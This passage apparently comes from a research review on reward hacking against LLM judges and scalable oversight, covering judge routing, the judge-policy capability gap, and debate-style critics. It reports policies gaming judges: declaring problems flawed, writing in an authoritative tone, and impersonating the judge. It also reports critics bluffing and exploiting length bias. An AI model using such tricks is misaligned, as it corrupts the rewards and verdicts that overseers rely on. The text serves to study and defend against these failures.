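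The stronger judge also added less than training with the fast model alone, which raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 3.6 points. Sending 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 added another 1.7. With random routing at the two lower rates, the policy scored below the one trained without DeepSeek-R1. That may be noise, or a fixed difference of 2 may give the routed pairs too much weight. A run in which DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair would have shown how much the stronger judge could add, but the researchers considered it too slow.

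"Equal cost" here means an equal number of calls, but DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, it took 540 seconds to judge the most uncertain 24% of pairs, against 361 for a random 24%. Choosing by uncertainty was still more efficient, since sending only the most uncertain 9% to DeepSeek-R1 took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, against 88.2% for the random 24%.

Using uncertainty takes less compute when it doesn't require a second judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates a range for each answer's reward and treats a wide range as a sign of noise. It replaces GRPO's uniform division by the standard deviation with one that gives answers with wide ranges less weight in the update.

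### Errors the judge is sure about

Routing can't correct a mistake that the first judge makes with confidence, because that pair is never sent to the second judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this matters on fixed answers, without training a policy. They accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the remaining pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev and GPT-6 were about equally accurate.

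Jev's confidence was a poorer guide on pairs where the worse answer had a more elaborate style. The chance that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one fell from 84% to 76%. On ordinary prose with no reference text, Li and colleagues found that every LLM judge they tested had close to chance accuracy but was still confident. Policies trained on preferences often write answers of this kind, so routing may be least reliable where developers most need it.

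Lee and colleagues also tried routing during training, with GPT-4o-mini as the second judge. This didn't clearly make the policy safer, and the policy refused more harmless requests that looked risky. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless answers that Jev was unsure about, so it was too inaccurate to be useful on those answers. Even much stronger judges were little help on the answers that Jev had confidently passed. Of ten such answers that human annotators labeled harmful, GPT-4o-mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one.

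## Judge skill, the gap to the policy, and adding a critic

Sending difficult answers to a stronger judge works only if a stronger judge exists. A company training its most capable model doesn't have one, and the judge it can afford to call thousands of times per run is often weaker than the policy. How much this matters depends on whether reward hacking is driven by the judge's own skill or by the gap between the judge and the policy. If it is skill, a judge that separates good answers from bad ones well is hard for any policy to exploit. If it is the gap, a judge that works for today's policy will fail with a more capable one.

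### The capability-gap account

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the gap account a mathematical form. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, $E_o$ for the overseer and $E_m$ for the model, and the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_m - E_o)/400}}$$

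An overseer with the same rating as the model wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. The odds depend only on the difference between the ratings, so they stay the same if both ratings rise by 400 points.

The researchers had language models play four such games, and one of them, debate, fits the gap account rather badly. In that game, a judge reads an argument between two models and has to pick the right side. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did no better than weaker ones. If that held generally, only the judge's skill would matter. However, the researchers didn't train any model against its overseer, so the games can't show how quickly a policy learns to exploit one.

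Zhou's experiment shows that reward hacking doesn't require a gap in skill between judge and policy. Zhou trained each policy on its own verdicts, so the judge that came to accept so many wrong answers was no weaker than the policy. Zhou also points out that the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most one minus the accuracy, which leaves more room for a difference when the policy is weaker. The difference can reach 80 percentage points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

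### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested the two accounts against each other. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out school mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the judge's probability that the final answer was correct, rescaled. Wang trained the policies in 12 policy-judge pairings, using GRPO without a KL penalty for at least 150 steps, and ran each pairing two to four times.

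To compare the judges fairly, Wang gave each one a pass mark that 80% of correct answers met at the start, then tracked the false-positive rate (FPR) at that mark. The fooled fraction $h$ measures how far this rate has risen from its starting value, $\text{FPR}_0$:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, $h$ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The pace of hacking is the step at which $h$ reaches 0.3 or 0.5, and the depth is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

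The judges accepted a growing share of the policies' held-out answers in all 11 judge-policy pairings where Wang recorded this. But in all 12 pairings, the policy's accuracy, averaged over runs, rose no more than 0.04 above its starting value, and with the weaker judges it fell. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy was 0.33 before training.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after 150 steps | Depth of hacking |
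|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47%, 58% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57%, 91% | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60%, 88% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59%, 94% | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60%, 91% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62%, 100% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68%, 100% | 0.09 | 0.98 |

The judges rank in nearly the same order by AUC as the policies they trained do by final accuracy. A more reliable judge therefore trained a better policy, but only in the sense that it did less harm, since even the best judge left its policy's accuracy unchanged.

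Wang repeated the training with rewards from an answer key to test whether the judges' rewards were the problem. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so for that policy they were. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which may be no real gain. A flat result for the smaller policy under the 7B judge is not evidence against that judge, because even a perfect reward hardly did better in the same number of steps.

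Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which made the policies appear to be learning. During training, a policy samples its words at random, whereas Wang tested the policies by always taking the most probable word. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, most of the increase came from the policy giving its most probable answer more often. With the 3B judge, for instance, the accuracy of sampled answers rose by 0.13 for the smaller policy and 0.23 for the larger one in 50 steps, while the accuracy of the most probable answer changed by 0.004 and 0.035.

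The wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Of 220 accepted wrong answers, 127 used the wrong method and 54 contained an arithmetic error. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain why the judges accepted them.

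### Testing judge skill against the gap

Across the 12 pairings, the depth of hacking correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). To test the gap account, Wang measured the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, so a larger number means the judge is further ahead. This gap correlated with depth at only −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. Neither the AUC nor the gap clearly predicted the pace of hacking.

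Wang had also planned two direct comparisons in advance. In each, the judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than of the larger one. If the gap account is right, the smaller policy should therefore start hacking its judge no earlier than the larger policy does. All the judges are Qwen2.5 models.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Gap | Step at which $h$ reached 0.3 | Step at which $h$ reached 0.5 | Depth |
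|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both comparisons contradict the prediction. In the first, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner where the gap was larger. That ratio slightly overstates the support for the judge account, because the 7B judge's fooled fraction levels off just below 0.5 and some runs never reached 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, the ratio is still 2.6. In both comparisons, the judge with the higher AUC took longer to be hacked.

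Even so, 12 pairings can't distinguish the accounts. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC (in log-odds) minus one of two constants, so AUC and the gap rank the judges identically within each policy. Only differences between the two policies could distinguish the accounts. The interval for the difference between the two correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Wang notes that even this interval is too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies and so aren't independent.

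A bigger limitation is that 11 of the 12 pairings used a judge at least as large as the policy. The gap account mainly concerns policies that are stronger than their judges, which the experiment barely tests. In the one exception, a 0.6-billion-parameter judge scored the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. But this judge came from the newer Qwen3 family and could solve 58.5% of the problems, against the policy's 61%, so it was much smaller than the policy but not much weaker. With this judge, hacking reached 0.3 after 18 steps, compared with 17 steps for the Qwen2.5 judge that was the same size as the policy.

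AUC also leaves much about hacking unexplained. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same AUC with the smaller policy, but the depth of hacking was 0.82 for one and 0.67 for the other. The difference may depend partly on which mistakes the policy happens to make. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest product of the judge's false-positive rate and the starting policy's tendency to trigger that flaw.

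### Training a critic against the policy

If the policy is more capable than its judge, one option is to use some of that capability to help the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The task was competition mathematics, and the researchers used the answer key only for measurement. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that but soon passed it.

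In the baseline, the judge reads the policy's solution and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. The reward $r$ is the share of verdicts that accept it. In the debate version, a critic first reads the solution and writes a short critique, which the judge reads before giving its verdicts. The solution still earns $r$, and the critique earns $1 - r$. If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the solution earns 0.75 and the critique earns 0.25. The critic's reward therefore rises when its critique leads the judge to reject the solution, and a wrong solution that the judge would accept without a critique earns little if the critic can expose the error. One model plays both roles with different instructions, and training improves it at both.

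In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key fell steadily. The policy had learned to declare problems flawed, to use an authoritative tone and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

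These tricks work on any problem, so they carry over easily to new ones. When Kenton and colleagues trained with the answer key, the reward rose much more on the training problems than on held-out ones. The difference was far smaller when they used the judge as the reward. They suggest that this is because mathematical skills are specific to certain problems, while the judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems.

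With the critic, the judge's reliability held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks on held-out problems were 0.726 for the baseline, 0.747 with the critic and 0.773 with the answer key as the reward. The critic therefore recovered

$$\frac{0.747 - 0.726}{0.773 - 0.726} = \frac{0.021}{0.047} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The percentage sounds more impressive than the two points behind it, and it isn't precise. The answer-key figure comes from one run, and if its true value were at the bottom of its 95% interval (0.759), the same two points would be about two thirds of the gap. The researchers also give a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent.

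Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the peak because, without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there. But the debate runs also trained more slowly. They used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The debate policy therefore had much less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so they don't show how long accuracy would have lasted at the lower rate. Slow training probably isn't the whole explanation, since accuracy in the debate runs levelled off about 40% of the way through and then didn't fall the way the baseline's did.

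### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can also win by exploiting the judge. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in these runs, in a blog post with the same title as the paper. When the judge rejects nearly everything, good and bad solutions get almost the same reward, so the policy has little to learn from.

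The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit, without limiting the critic's private reasoning. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. All three worked about equally well, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The drawback of a short limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

The limit didn't make the critic honest. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward of $1 - r$ gave it no reason to, and late in training it rarely did. It pointed out real errors but also quibbled about the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this acceptable because developers would keep only the policy's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues one side as strongly as possible, but they admit that the critic's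 use of bold type and capital letters falls short of that ideal.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had a more mixed result. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false criticisms, and reward hacking got worse over training. Kenton and colleagues note that the policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues cut its private reasoning to 768 tokens, which would also have weakened its critiques. The two results are compatible in that a policy can improve while the judge becomes less reliable overall, as long as the judge still tends to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.

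Other remedies failed. Kenton and colleagues had the judge pick the better of two solutions, hoping that a correct solution would make the errors in a wrong one easier to see. The policy exploited this judge faster than the baseline judge, because the comparison judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Comparisons had worked well in the *ArenaRL* experiment, where the problem was that single scores were too close together, but a clearer signal doesn't help if it rewards the judge's biases. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps also gave a lower peak and a faster decline.

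It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics kept fixed did no better than the baseline. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) reached a different conclusion. Instead of training models, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On coding questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Selecting the critiques as well made almost no difference.

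The small number of questions is a limitation, but the use of best-of-n may be a bigger one, because it can choose only among solutions that the model already writes. A policy trained for hundreds of steps can develop behaviors that were very rare at first, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to them.

### When a critique improves the judge's verdicts

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at what makes a critique useful to a judge. They also did no training and measured only how well the judge labeled answers as right or wrong. Their critic was free to agree with the answer, so it had no incentive to invent faults. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems to the original code and logic tasks. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

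| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Answer and its author's defense | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
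| Math | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues mainly compare full debate with a defense by the answer's author, and debate helps in about five of the eight rows. But a judge in ordinary reinforcement learning sees only the answer. Compared with that baseline, adding one critique gives a clear gain in only four rows, by 7 to 19 points. On mathematics, letting the author defend the answer made every judge worse.

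Elasky and colleagues found that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the original five pairings, the judges that benefited did their own checking in most of the transcripts the researchers reviewed, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, because it mostly summarized what the critic had written. Where critiques helped, they cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. False positives were the errors that did the most harm in the arithmetic experiments.

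A gap between the models can therefore be useful, since a critic no better than the judge has nothing to add, but it also makes the judge depend on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although the questions the critic got wrong were probably harder. This critic had no incentive to mislead the judge. A reward of $1 - r$ creates one, which may be why critics learned to bluff in both training experiments.

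### Starting reliability and the rate of decline

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. This fits both accounts of reward hacking, because weakening a judge both lowers its skill and widens its gap to the policy.

The critic helped the weakened judge, and letting the policy reply to the critique helped further. With the standard judge, a reply had made no difference in preliminary runs. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured single verdicts. A reply may matter more over a long training run, by stopping the critic from winning with bluffs.

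With the extra reply, the weakened judge trained a policy almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critique. The weakened judge's Matthews correlation started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a low level slows learning.

As a hypothetical example, suppose judge A's rewards start with 80% of the correct signal and lose 20 percentage points every 100 steps, while judge B's start with 50% and lose 5 points. Judge A is the better reward for the first 200 steps. By step 400, both have averaged 40%, but A's rewards now carry no signal and B's still carry 30%. Judge A would therefore look better in a short experiment and worse in a long one.

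The suggestion rests on one comparison between two sets of curves, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. Wang's results also show that level and rate aren't independent, since judges with a higher AUC at the start generally let fewer wrong answers through later. Starting reliability therefore partly predicts the decline, but only roughly. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, judges with nearly equal agreement before training led to opposite results.

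A judge doesn't always get worse as the policy trains, either. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) repeatedly tested a frozen scoring model on 1,024 of the policy's latest answers, and its AUC showed no significant change in five of six runs. In the sixth, AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932 while the share of answers that the policy finished fell from 36% to 2%. The scoring model had not been trained on unfinished answers. Even in the other five runs, the best cutoff between right and wrong answers moved between 0.33 and 0.64. That shift would make a reward with a fixed pass mark less accurate, but it would affect GRPO with graded scores less. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, the gap between the average reward and the policy's true accuracy also stayed flat, though only over 100 steps.

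Measuring the rate of decline requires correct labels for answers from several stages of training. In mathematics, an answer key provides these labels. For preferences, people would have to rate new answers every few hundred steps. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a more powerful LLM judge instead of people, which would be cheaper but would miss any error both judges make.
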